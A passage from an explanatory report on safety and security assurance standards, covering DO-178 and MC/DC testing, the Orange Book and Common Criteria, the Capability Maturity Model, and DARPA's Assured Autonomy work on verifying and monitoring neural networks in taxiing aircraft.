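Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The reduction in tests grows quickly as rules get longer. A rule with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC typically needs only 11 tests.

A weaker criterion, decision coverage, requires only that the whole rule be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Suppose a programmer types "or" in place of "and", so that weight on either side opens the spoilers. A test with weight on both sides opens them, and a test with all three conditions false leaves them shut. Both results are correct, so the software passes. Tests 2 and 3 expose the mistake, because the faulty software opens the spoilers with weight on one side only. In flight, the same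 mistake would let a single faulty sensor open the spoilers and destroy the wing's lift.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports that many surveyed developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Some of the difficulty came from a lack of published guidance. NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins tried to remedy this with a joint tutorial, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001).

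This expensive testing also checks whether the requirements are detailed enough. Engineers have to derive the tests from the written requirements, but they measure coverage on the code. Rushby observes that they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Branches that no test reaches also reveal code that nobody asked for, which might do something unexpected in flight.

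MC/DC doesn't check whether the requirement itself is right. In September 1993 an A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway. Its right wheels touched down several seconds before the left ones, and water kept the wheels from spinning up. Neither condition in the rule was met, so the spoilers stayed shut at first, the aircraft overran the runway and two people died. Elliott uses this flight as an example of a level B failure. Correct code would have passed all four tests, because the spoilers did what their designers had specified. In the terms used earlier, the rule would pass verification and fail validation.

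### Why should correct software fail less often?

Engineers can measure how fast a valve wears out and enter that rate in a fault tree, but software doesn't wear out. DO-178B therefore states that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate and that safety analysts can't use it as one. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority takes the same view. Under its *Aviation Software*, engineers judge a software hazard by its worst credible result alone, because a flaw will produce the same failure whenever the same conditions recur.

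Regulators state their requirements as failure rates, such as one failure in a billion hours. The objectives in DO-178B, however, are all about whether the software is correct, and level A has more of them than level C. It is unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate, and Rushby thinks this question has received too little attention.

Rushby's answer builds on work by Littlewood, a software reliability researcher who had sat on the DO-178B committee, and others. It begins with the idea that software could be perfect, meaning that it would never cause a dangerous failure however long it ran. This is a stronger property than correctness, since software can match its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but careful checking can make it more likely. Perfect software never fails, so only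 the imperfect case contributes to the risk:

chance of failure = chance that the software is imperfect × chance that it fails if it is imperfect

If a program has a one in 10 chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and a flawed program would fail once in every 100 uses, the overall chance of failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000 per use. More evidence of correctness lowers the chance of a flaw, and more testing under realistic conditions lowers the rate at which a flawed program would fail.

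Nuclear and aviation regulators rely on different halves of this formula. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is flawed and require enough random testing to show that it fails less than about once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that flawed software will fail, so they must rely entirely on evidence that the software is correct. To meet the target for level A, the chance that the software is flawed would have to be about one in a billion.

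Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this. Software had contributed to several incidents and one accident with serious injuries, on aircraft types that had flown far less than a billion hours. That suggests a failure rate of perhaps one in 10 million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, though they take no credit for it under DO-178B. Such testing might plausibly show that flawed software fails less than once in 1,000 hours, in which case level A would only need to limit the chance that the software is imperfect to about one in 10,000. These figures are rough, and Rushby admits to simplifying the mathematics, which strictly applies to failures per use and needs more care for failures per hour. Rushby explains how evidence of correctness can reduce the risk of failure, but cannot confirm from this argument that the reduction is large enough.

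### Some of the safety comes from outside the text

The record was nevertheless very good when Rushby revised the study in about 2012. No crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. That count excludes Warsaw, where the software followed its specification. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software, working as designed, responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Warsaw and the MAX crashes fit another of Rushby's findings, that almost all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178B seems good at making code match its requirements but much weaker at catching wrong requirements.

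The standard itself partly explains the good record, because its objectives reflect long experience and the lessons of past accidents. It also helps that airliners are similar and change slowly, so one set of objectives suits nearly all of them, and a committee that takes years to agree can keep the standard up to date.

Other reasons have little to do with the document's contents. Only a few companies make aircraft systems, and most have decades of experience and take safety seriously for its own sake. Boeing and Airbus have traditionally watched their suppliers closely. The FAA also relies on "designated engineering representatives", whom it approves but the manufacturers employ. Rushby sees advantages in this arrangement, because these engineers know the product well and there are enough of them to follow a project from start to finish, though critics could object that it lets manufacturers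 police themselves.

Rushby worried that these conditions were weakening as manufacturers outsourced software to firms without a safety tradition and supervised them less. The same concern applies to any industry that adopts only the objectives. Copying all 66 objectives would not give an AI company the experienced suppliers, the slow pace of change or the regulator that can ground an aircraft.

### How a civil standard entered defence

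On 29 June 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, reversed the Pentagon's usual order of preference in a memo, *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994). Buyers were to describe the performance they wanted and leave the method to the supplier. If that was impractical, they were to use a non-government standard, and a military standard only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver". Perry also told managers to treat many military standards as guidance only.

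Perry wanted access to commercial technology, above all in electronics, where civilian products were advancing faster than military ones. The old rules also kept some suppliers away and made others run separate factories. In *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?*, McNally (1997), an Air Force officer, mentions two Motorola plants in Phoenix, a world-class commercial one and an obsolete one for defence. To meet a specification for white gloves, one manufacturer had set up a special production line and charged $32 for a pair nearly identical to its $20 commercial one.

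McNally supported the aim but thought the armed services were pursuing it too zealously. They were banning military specifications without checking whether a commercial equivalent existed. An aerospace trade association complained that the Pentagon was cancelling documents that defined up to a third of the parts on most aircraft. Fighter aircraft expose circuit boards to heat, cold and vibration that commercial parts may not survive. Some commercial vendors had threatened to sue if test results for their equipment became public, which made it harder for the military to know what it was buying. Another worry was that if suppliers could choose their own parts, the services would have to stock too many kinds of spares.

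Most of these objections concern hardware. Vibration doesn't damage software, and a flight-control program for a military transport does much the same job as one for an airliner. This may be why DO-178 moved into defence fairly easily. Military organisations shifted towards it from 2167A and its successor, according to *DO-178B and DO-254*, a trade-press article in Military Embedded Systems.

Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) now names DO-178C, a civil standard, as the way to achieve software assurance on Australian military aircraft. According to DASA, the American military's airworthiness criteria allow either civil or military standards, and projects can combine MIL-STD-882E for system safety with DO-178C for software. Britain's Ministry of Defence also accepts the civil standards but lets older aircraft stay on an earlier military one.

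Combining the two standards makes sense because DO-178's levels measure harm to the aircraft and the people on board. A program could release a bomb over the wrong village without harming either, so a military user needs some other analysis to recognise the hazard. The independent check doesn't carry over either. Armed forces generally certify their own aircraft without FAA approval, and military customers have more freedom than airlines to decide whether to follow DO-178C, as Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (2021) points out. In the terms set out at the start, defence adopted the vocabulary and the technique but supplied its own requirement and check.

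### A military standard that went the other way

Perry's policy also transferred some military practice to civilians. In November 1994 the Department of Defense announced MIL-STD-498, a software development standard it had written with industry. The new standard replaced three older ones, including 2167A, and eliminated 30 of the forms that specified what documents a supplier had to deliver. The Pentagon intended it as a stopgap and promised to cancel it once a commercial standard was available.

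Two American industry bodies, the IEEE and the Electronic Industries Association, soon published J-STD-016, which is largely MIL-STD-498 with the military language removed. They then put some of the same material into IEEE/EIA 12207, the American version of an international standard for managing software projects from first idea to retirement. The Pentagon cancelled MIL-STD-498 in 1998. This transfer to civilian use is well documented, and it is unusual because the military wanted to give its standard away.

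Less carried over from the military to civilian use than the word "standard" might suggest. The documents cover activities and records such as requirements analysis, design, testing and the control of changes. They help a company run an orderly project, but they don't assign levels according to how many people a failure could kill. The civilian versions also lacked a customer who could insist on their use, as the Pentagon could with 2167A.

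In its current guidance, DASA, a military authority, prefers the 2017 international edition of 12207 for managing software over its life. 12207 is a civilian standard, though its American edition once absorbed military text. It is hard to say how much of MIL-STD-498 survives in the 2017 edition, because that edition descends from the international document, which also had other sources.

### Why neural networks fit badly

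DO-178 is written for software whose developers can specify what each part should do. The developers of the medical drone's neural network can't do this. They can require it to spot a power line at 40 metres, but they can't break this down into requirements for individual lines of code. The network recognises a wire using millions of numbers adjusted in training, and no engineer can say which of them implements "ignore the shadow of a branch". Most of the standard depends on tracing each requirement to code and then to tests, and developers can't continue that trace into the trained network.

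Code coverage fails in a different way. The code that runs a network is short and repetitive. It multiplies and adds numbers, and in many networks the main decision is whether a result is negative, in which case the code replaces it with zero. Processing one photograph can exercise both outcomes thousands of times, so a single test might come close to full MC/DC. Each spoiler test checked a rule that someone had written, but coverage of the network's code confirms only that the arithmetic ran. A network with random numbers in place of trained ones could score just as well.

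Under Rushby's formula, aviation depends on the chance that software is perfect, but a network whose specification allows it to miss one wire in 100 is certainly imperfect. Its developers would have to measure how often it fails, as the nuclear regulators do. That works for a target of one in 1,000. But to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, some 10,000 years.

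A second network may add little protection if it learned from the same pictures as the first, and DO-178B warns that even the protection gained from writing two separate versions of a program usually can't be measured. DO-178C's supplements don't cover learned behaviour, and aviation bodies have been drafting separate standards for machine learning.

The existing text offers one way to limit the problem. If a simpler monitor can detect a dangerous output and stop it, the monitor is held to the higher level, and the software it checks may drop to the level set for merely losing that function. On the drone, a conventional program could enforce the fixed minimum altitude from the safety case, regardless of the network's output. Engineers could write requirements for that program, trace them to its code and test every decision. The program would not help during the descent to the clinic, when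 the drone has to go below that altitude and depends on the network to detect the wires.

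## What happened when the Pentagon set security ratings for commercial computers?

Commercial vendors built products to meet the lower grades and largely gave up on the higher ones. In 1983 the Pentagon published a scale of security grades for computers, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after its cover. Government evaluators then rated commercial products against it. Features from the lower grades, such as logs of who opened which file, are now common in ordinary operating systems. The top grade required a mathematical proof about the design, and evaluators awarded it only four times in 15 years.

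### From building secure computers to grading them

The problem began in the 1960s with time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Until then, a defence agency could run a secret job alone on a machine in a locked vault. On a shared machine, secret data sat in the same memory as other people's programs. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), an Air Force panel estimated in 1972 that the lack of computers that could safely serve users with different clearances cost $100 million a year.

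The panel wanted one small piece of software, which it called a security kernel, to check every attempt to reach data. The kernel had to protect itself from tampering and be simple enough for engineers to analyse completely. The Air Force at first expected to pay contractors to build such systems. But some of its senior executives thought industry would solve any problem worth solving, and in 1976 the funding for its main project collapsed.

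Stephen Walker, an official in the defence secretary's office, then drove a change of strategy. The government would publish criteria, vendors would build products for general sale, and a new centre would grade them. Lipner (2015) writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that vendors disliked this less than building to government specifications. Lipner worked on the early Air Force projects and later managed secure-systems development at the computer maker Digital Equipment.

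Walker proposed to house the centre at the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), pounded the desk and threatened to go to the President to stop the plan. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981, which put an intelligence agency in charge of the outside check on commercial products.

### Seven grades

The evaluation counts below come from Lipner and cover 1984 to 1998. They include repeat evaluations of new versions, so the number of distinct products was smaller.

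| Class | Main addition | Evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Minimal or no protection | Not counted |
| C1 | Users control who can open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit logs, and no leftover data in newly created files | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that the computer enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
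| A1 | Mathematical proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

The big step is from C to B. In a C system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. A B system also compares the file's label with the user's clearance, and the owner can't override the result. Users may read only files labelled at or below their own level, and their programs may write only to files labelled at or above it. The second rule is meant to contain hostile programs. Without it, a game with hidden code, run by an analyst with Top Secret clearance, could copy a Top Secret file into an unclassified one. Oddly, the rule also lets someone with a Secret clearance add to a Top Secret file that they can't read.

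For an A1 rating, a vendor had to carry this logic a long way into the design. The Orange Book's text, reproduced in FAS's *The Rainbow Books*, asks for these steps:

1. Write the security policy as a mathematical model and prove that the model is consistent with its own axioms.
2. Write a formal top-level specification, which describes what the security functions do, including their effects and error messages.
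3. Show that the specification obeys the model, by formal proof where tools exist and by informal argument elsewhere.
4. Match the specification to the source code, by hand if necessary, and test that the running system behaves as specified.

The vendor also had to search for covert channels, which are ways to leak data without writing to a file. For example, a Top Secret program could keep the processor busy to signal a one and leave it idle to signal a zero, while a program with a lower clearance measured the delays. If the program sent 10 signals a second, a page of 1,000 characters would leak in about 13 minutes. Developers found they couldn't remove every covert channel from a shared machine, so the Orange Book required them to estimate each remaining channel's maximum speed and justify leaving it in place.

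The proof covered only the design. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, that would have extended it to the code, but proving code was too slow with the tools of the day. On one project, trained specialists verified two to six lines a day. At that pace, one person would have needed between 35 and 110 years to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote two leading experts in automated proof, Boyer and Moore, who called design proof without code proof a "travesty". Peter Neumann of SRI disagreed, arguing that proofs about code were irrelevant if the specification was wrong and that design proof was a good way to find flaws early. Both arguments have some force. A1 could expose a bad design, much as a review of requirements might have exposed the Warsaw spoiler rule, but a programmer could still make a mistake in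 carrying out a good one.

### Surprises in evaluation

Vendors had helped to draft the criteria and thought they knew what the evaluators wanted. A 1982 draft gave IBM's access-control program RACF as an example of a likely C2 product, but in 1984 it received only a C1. According to Lipner, people at the time thought this was because RACF didn't ensure that a new file was free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that doing so would slow the machine too much. A competing product, ACF2, included the control and received a C2.

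Other disputes were harder to foresee. The final version of the Orange Book omitted the draft's examples, and most of the evaluators had not written it. They and the vendors argued over what counted as a "named object" and whether the rules applied to operators who could walk up to the machine. One participant in their online forum wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded detailed design documents even for C2 products, so vendors hired people to write documents that their programmers didn't use.

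By 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year, according to the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, which drew on interviews with vendors. A product took three to six years to develop and often received its rating after a newer version had replaced it. One of the centre's staff told the committee, "We don't speed things up." Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, spent five years in evaluation before receiving an A1 rating in 1991.

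The committee found no detectable loss of sales among vendors without a rating, which may explain why vendors would not put up with the delays. Even agencies that nominally required rated products bought whatever was available and compatible with what they had. The committee examined 30 government requests for bids from 1989, ten of them from defence organisations. Five of the 30 contained no security requirement. Five of the defence requests cited the official security standards, but three of those didn't specify a grade. The Air Force dropped a requirement that personal computers meet the C2 grade because no product did.

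The government created some demand for the lower security grades. A 1987 policy called "C2 by '92" told agencies to use C2 systems for sensitive work by 1992. Completed evaluations rose from four in 1990 to 17 in 1994, and most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2. Civilian customers therefore got the same access controls and logs as the military, even if they had not asked for them. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway.

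### Why Digital cancelled its secure kernel

Digital Equipment conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. Full trials at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The trials went well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990.

Lipner made that decision and told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling was better business than selling an unprofitable product. The kernel ran on hardware near the end of its life. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential users complained. Many customers had also moved from shared machines to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but didn't expect sales to repay the expense.

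Export controls were another reason. The State Department reviewed each foreign sale of a B3 or A1 system, and Lipner expected this to interfere with sales even to NATO allies. The National Academies reported that the government had granted every export licence sought for these systems in the previous three years, about 15 a year. The harm therefore more likely came from delay and uncertainty than from refusals, although vendors may not have sought licences for sales they expected to lose.

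Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough buyers, and a manager who cancels a product has a reason to say nobody wanted it. But Honeywell had a similar experience. It sold fewer than 30 units of the original version of SCOMP, the first A1 system, and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5% compared with a B3 rating, so Honeywell aimed for B3.

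Civilian customers had little use for the strongest protections. Banks worried more about someone altering an account than about disclosure, and they had no equivalent of military clearances. Some military users also had trouble with these protections. In a Navy experiment with secure email, a system that strictly enforced the rules for security labels was almost unusable. Exceptions made such systems practical, but also undermined the mathematical case for trusting them.

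### What became the Common Criteria

The American scheme was open only to American vendors, so European governments set up their own, and a company selling in both the United States and Europe needed two evaluations. In the late 1990s a shared international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both.

The Common Criteria also settled a disagreement about whether to grade security features separately from assurance that they work. Each Orange Book class bundled the two. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains the difference with two picnic tables that look the same, only one of which is made of treated timber. Bundling gave buyers a simple label and stopped vendors from choosing a senseless mixture of features. But a vendor with a very simple device couldn't get a high grade for building it extremely well, because the high grades also required elaborate features.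 The Common Criteria mostly followed the Europeans in letting vendors choose features and assurance separately.

The first Common Criteria evaluations kept the Orange Book's heavy paperwork. By then, independent researchers were publishing flaws in commercial products, and Lipner reports that evaluated products stood up to attack no better than others. This damages the case for evaluation, but the evidence comes from the commercial grades, and A1 systems were too rare to compare. Member governments concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit and moved to protection profiles, which list the security features for one type of product and the tests that check them. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, wasn't worth its cost.

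Under the present system, a developer hires an accredited laboratory to test its product, and member countries accept the resulting certificate. But without a shared protection profile, countries need to recognise only the two lowest assurance levels, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* warns buyers not to judge a product's risk by its certificate alone.

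The scheme is still gaining members, and Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* records 36 participating countries in August 2025. Britain, however, stopped issuing certificates in 2019, partly because few developers wanted them. Certified products include smart cards, network equipment and disk encryption. The Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) reports that the European Union has based its own certification rules on the same standard. The Pentagon's idea of having outsiders grade commercial products therefore spread widely, but mostly without the proofs required for its highest rating.

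### Rating the company instead of the product

The Pentagon had more commercial success with the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which rates how an organisation develops software. It came from the Software Engineering Institute, which the Pentagon has funded at Carnegie Mellon University since 1984. The Air Force wanted a way to judge which contractors could deliver software on time and within budget. The institute published a questionnaire in 1987 and the full model in 1991.

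The model has five levels. At level 1, success depends on talented individuals. A level 2 organisation plans its projects, tracks their costs and controls changes. At level 3, all its projects follow a common process. At level 4 the organisation also measures quality, and at level 5 it uses those measurements to keep improving. Rating an organisation doesn't involve testing its software, so a level 5 company could carefully build a product to meet a dangerous requirement.

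Commercial adoption was uneven. Indian outsourcing companies took up the model eagerly, and by the early 2000s they held a large share of the world's level 5 ratings. A bank in New York couldn't easily judge a programming team in Bangalore, so a rating from a respected American scheme gave it some reassurance. Companies that sold packaged software had less to gain, because their customers could try the product. James Bach, then at the software company Borland, argued in *The Immaturity of the CMM* (1994) that Microsoft, Apple and other successful firms would probably rate only level 1.

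There is some evidence that the model improved quality. In 1994, Herbsleb and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute collected results from 13 organisations. Among those that reported defects found after release, the median fall was 39% a year. But the institute was assessing its own model, and the organisations had volunteered their data, which companies with bad results had little reason to do. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) compared 30 products from one company more carefully. Products built under more mature processes had fewer defects, even after allowing for differences such as size, but this may not hold at other companies.

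The rating also avoided some of the Orange Book's problems. It applied to the organisation, so a new release didn't make it obsolete, and one assessment could help a company win many contracts. A company could reach level 2 or 3 without inventing new technology.

### When does a company change its civilian product?

A company that sells one product to both military and civilian customers will extend a defence practice to it when

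profit from added sales + avoided losses + avoided penalties > added cost

Suppose a company sells $200 million of software a year and keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit (all numbers here are invented). Meeting a defence security standard would cost $6 million a year. If the company didn't meet the standard, it would lose a quarter of its defence sales. No law requires better security, but it would also save the company $1 million a year in repairs and compensation.

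| Defence share of sales | Profit kept | Avoided losses | Added cost | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $10 million | $1 million | $6 million | Gain of $5 million |
| 20% | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million | Break-even |
| 5% | $1.25 million | $1 million | $6 million | Loss of $3.75 million |
| 2% | $0.5 million | $1 million | $6 million | Loss of $4.5 million |

A large defence share gives a company reason to meet the standard only if the military refuses to buy products that fall short. Suppose buyers waive the requirement so often that a company ignoring it would lose just 5% of its defence sales. Even at a 40% defence share, meeting the standard protects only $2 million in profit, so the company does better to ignore it. Vendors in the 1980s described a similar situation.

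A regulator can give a company with a small defence share enough reason to comply. If ignoring the standard carried a one in five chance of a $20 million fine, complying would save an expected $4 million a year. The company with a 5% defence share would then gain $6.25 million from complying, just above the $6 million cost, and so would comply.

If a company can cheaply make a separate military version, it can keep its defence customers without changing the civilian product, so defence sales no longer give it a reason to change that product. This helps to explain why C2 reached ordinary users and A1 didn't. Vendors could add C2 features to the operating systems they already sold, but an A1 system was a special product with its own kernel.

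### The Pentagon's share, then and now

MacKenzie and Pottinger call the American military the world's most important single customer for computers from the 1940s onward, and by the mid-1990s it had more than two million of them. But the civilian market had grown much larger. In 1991 the National Academies noted that major vendors often earned half or more of their revenue abroad. All American customers, including the Pentagon, made up the rest, so the Pentagon's share must have been well below half. Lipner concluded that even the whole government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on an NSA project, describes the government market as far too small to influence successful vendors.

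The Pentagon's share of the AI market appears to be smaller still. In the summer of 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. That June, OpenAI said its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million on OpenAI within a year, it would have supplied about 2% of that revenue, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The comparison leaves out any military use of OpenAI's models through other contractors. It also leaves out the prestige of a defence contract, which might help win other customers and so be worth more than the payments.

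## What did DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme produce, and has civil aviation used it?

The programme produced software tools, several vehicle demonstrations and a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Researchers still use the network as a test case, and NASA has adopted it for its civil aviation research. Regulators in Europe and the United States are preparing rules for machine learning that share some of DARPA's ideas, but they credit other sources and began some of the work separately.

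DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, can influence industry without relying on buying power, because it can pay for a method that nobody else would fund and then give it away.

### Why DARPA started the programme

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy on 16 August 2017. Its programme manager, Sandeep Neema, argued that existing safety standards assume a human operator and a system that doesn't keep learning in service. Counting accidents was not a practical substitute for those standards. Neema's launch briefing, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), cited a RAND Corporation estimate that proving a self-driving car safe by road testing could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

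Neema used car brakes to explain the problem. Engineers can make a good safety case for an electronic brake when a driver presses the pedal, but not for the same brake when a camera and a trained network decide when to apply it.

The programme aimed for "continual assurance", which DARPA's web page *Assured Autonomy* describes as assurance that engineers give provisionally at design time, then monitor and update as the system and its surroundings change. Neema planned three phases between 2018 and 2022, lasting 18, 15 and 15 months. In Neema's briefing and on the web page, DARPA promised several awards and publicly available tools but gave no total budget.

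The briefing also included targets, which Neema offered as illustrations:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers needed to describe the system's state | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in the system | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing needed for monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the safety case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, compared with the 10,000–100,000 then needed | One tenth | One hundredth | One thousandth |

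Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army vehicle centre supplied vehicles and test problems, while universities and smaller companies supplied most of the methods. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first phase. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked on Boeing's taxiing aircraft. HRL Laboratories worked on an Army off-road vehicle whose network sorted laser-scanner readings into ground and obstacles. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania helped a Northrop Grumman undersea vehicle inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map. DARPA called these projects early signs of progress but didn't report results against Neema's targets.

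### Proving what a network can output

A verification tool takes a range of possible inputs, follows the network's arithmetic through and calculates a range that the output can never leave.

An invented network with only two hidden units is enough to demonstrate the method. It slows an aircraft down when the painted centreline drifts away from the middle of the camera's picture. The input, x, is the line's position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The hidden units calculate:

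a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

The output is the cut in speed, in metres per second:

y = 2a + 2b

The engineers want to prove that the network never cuts the speed by more than 3 metres per second.

1. They bound each hidden unit. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b.
2. They combine the bounds. The output is at most 2 × 1 + 2 × 1, or 4. That is above 3, so they have not proved the property.
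3. They look for slack in the estimate. It assumes that a and b can both equal 1, which would put the line at both edges of the picture at once.
4. They split the inputs at zero. When x is between 0 and 1, b is 0 and the output is at most 2. When x is between −1 and 0, a is 0 and the output is again at most 2.

The two halves cover every possible input, so the network never cuts the speed by more than 2 metres per second. Testing a thousand values of x would have suggested the same answer but left the values in between unchecked.

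Splitting quickly produces a very large number of cases. Each hidden unit of this kind is either zero or active, so 30 of them can have about a billion combinations. Practical tools avoid examining most of these, but large networks are still hard to check. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a version of Boeing's taxiing network that takes in pictures of 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 216,000 inputs, and has more than two million adjustable numbers.

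Deciding which inputs the proof should cover is harder. In the invented example, the range from −1 to 1 includes every possible input. With camera images, if engineers let every pixel take any value, most of the resulting pictures are meaningless static with no right answer. If they instead start from a real photograph and let each pixel vary a little, the proof covers small changes to that photograph, but not a later picture with frost on the tarmac. Nobody has a formula for "every picture this camera could take of a runway", so no proof can establish that the next picture belongs to the set it covers.

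### Keeping the network within limits

Run-time assurance accepts that the network may be wrong and tries to stop its mistakes from causing harm. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, describe the arrangement in ASTM F3269, a civilian standard for drones:

1. The network proposes a command.
2. A monitor, built to much stricter standards than the network, checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit.
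3. While the aircraft is well inside the limit, a switch passes the network's command to the controls.
4. When the aircraft gets too close, the switch gives control to a simple backup, which might only apply the brakes.

The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to work. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, points 10 degrees away from the centreline and must stay within 5 metres of it. The monitor takes half a second to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2.5 metres per second each second. The aircraft travels 2.5 metres before braking and another 5 metres before it stops. At that angle, those 7.5 metres take it 1.3 metres further from the centreline, so the switch must begin before the aircraft is 3.7 metres from the centreline.

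At 10 metres per second, the same aircraft needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 4.3 metres. The backup would have to take over when the aircraft was only 0.7 metres from the line, so it would constantly interrupt the network. A tighter limit or a higher speed makes the arrangement less useful, however good the monitor is.

The FAA has asked why designers shouldn't use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safety. On a runway, the backup can keep the aircraft safe by stopping it, but an aircraft that is always stopped can't make its journey. In the air, there may be no equally simple way to make the aircraft safe, and engineers have to show that the backup can handle every situation in which it might take over.

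*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) nevertheless describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove enough about neural networks. Pilots already fly with something similar, the Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which monitors a human pilot instead of a neural network.

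A monitor that takes the aircraft's position from the same camera and network it is checking has the same weakness as the drone's duplicate networks, so it needs another source for the position, such as an accurate satellite receiver. Neema also wanted monitors that detect when a camera's pictures no longer resemble the training data, but resemblance is hard to define. If an old centreline is still faintly visible beside the new one, a picture of the runway may look ordinary overall, and the network may follow the wrong line.

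Making such a monitor more sensitive produces false alarms. If a camera takes 10 pictures a second and the monitor wrongly rejects one in 1,000, the aircraft will stop for no reason about every 100 seconds.

### Safety cases that change during operation

DARPA wanted a safety case that software could re-evaluate while the vehicle was moving, whereas an ordinary safety case is finished before the system enters service. Neema called the evidence for it "conditional" because each piece is valid only while certain conditions hold.

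Suppose tests show that a taxiing network estimates the aircraft's position accurately in 99% of pictures in normal light and in 80% when the sun is low. Its safety case requires 95%. During a taxi in the late afternoon, a monitor judges that there is a 90% chance that the low sun is affecting the camera. The confidence in the next estimate is then

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.819

This is below 95%, so the claim that the aircraft can follow the line no longer has enough support, and the aircraft slows down or stops. When a cloud covers the sun, the confidence rises and the aircraft continues.

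Updating the case doesn't improve the original evidence. The 80% comes from the pictures that testers happened to collect, and the calculation leaves out any condition nobody thought of. If the first snow of winter covers the line, the software may still report high confidence because the light is good.

The tools were also immature. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) reviewed several programs for building safety cases and found that two could produce a case but not keep it up to date. One, AdvoCATE, had already supported a safety case for an unmanned aircraft.

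### The network that follows the centreline

Boeing's taxiing system, TaxiNet, is the programme's best-documented test case. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. A neural network uses the images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer.

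In one version, which *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes, the aircraft is a Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 metres per second in Washington state, and the steering rule is

steering angle = −0.74 × distance − 0.44 × heading error

An aircraft 5 metres from the line and pointing 10 degrees further away gets a steering angle of −3.7 − 4.4, or about −8 degrees, which turns it back. If the aircraft is instead 2 metres to one side and parallel to the line, the right command is about −1.5 degrees. But if glare makes the network estimate that the aircraft is 2 metres to the other side, the command becomes +1.5 degrees and the aircraft steers away from the line, even though every part after the network is working correctly.

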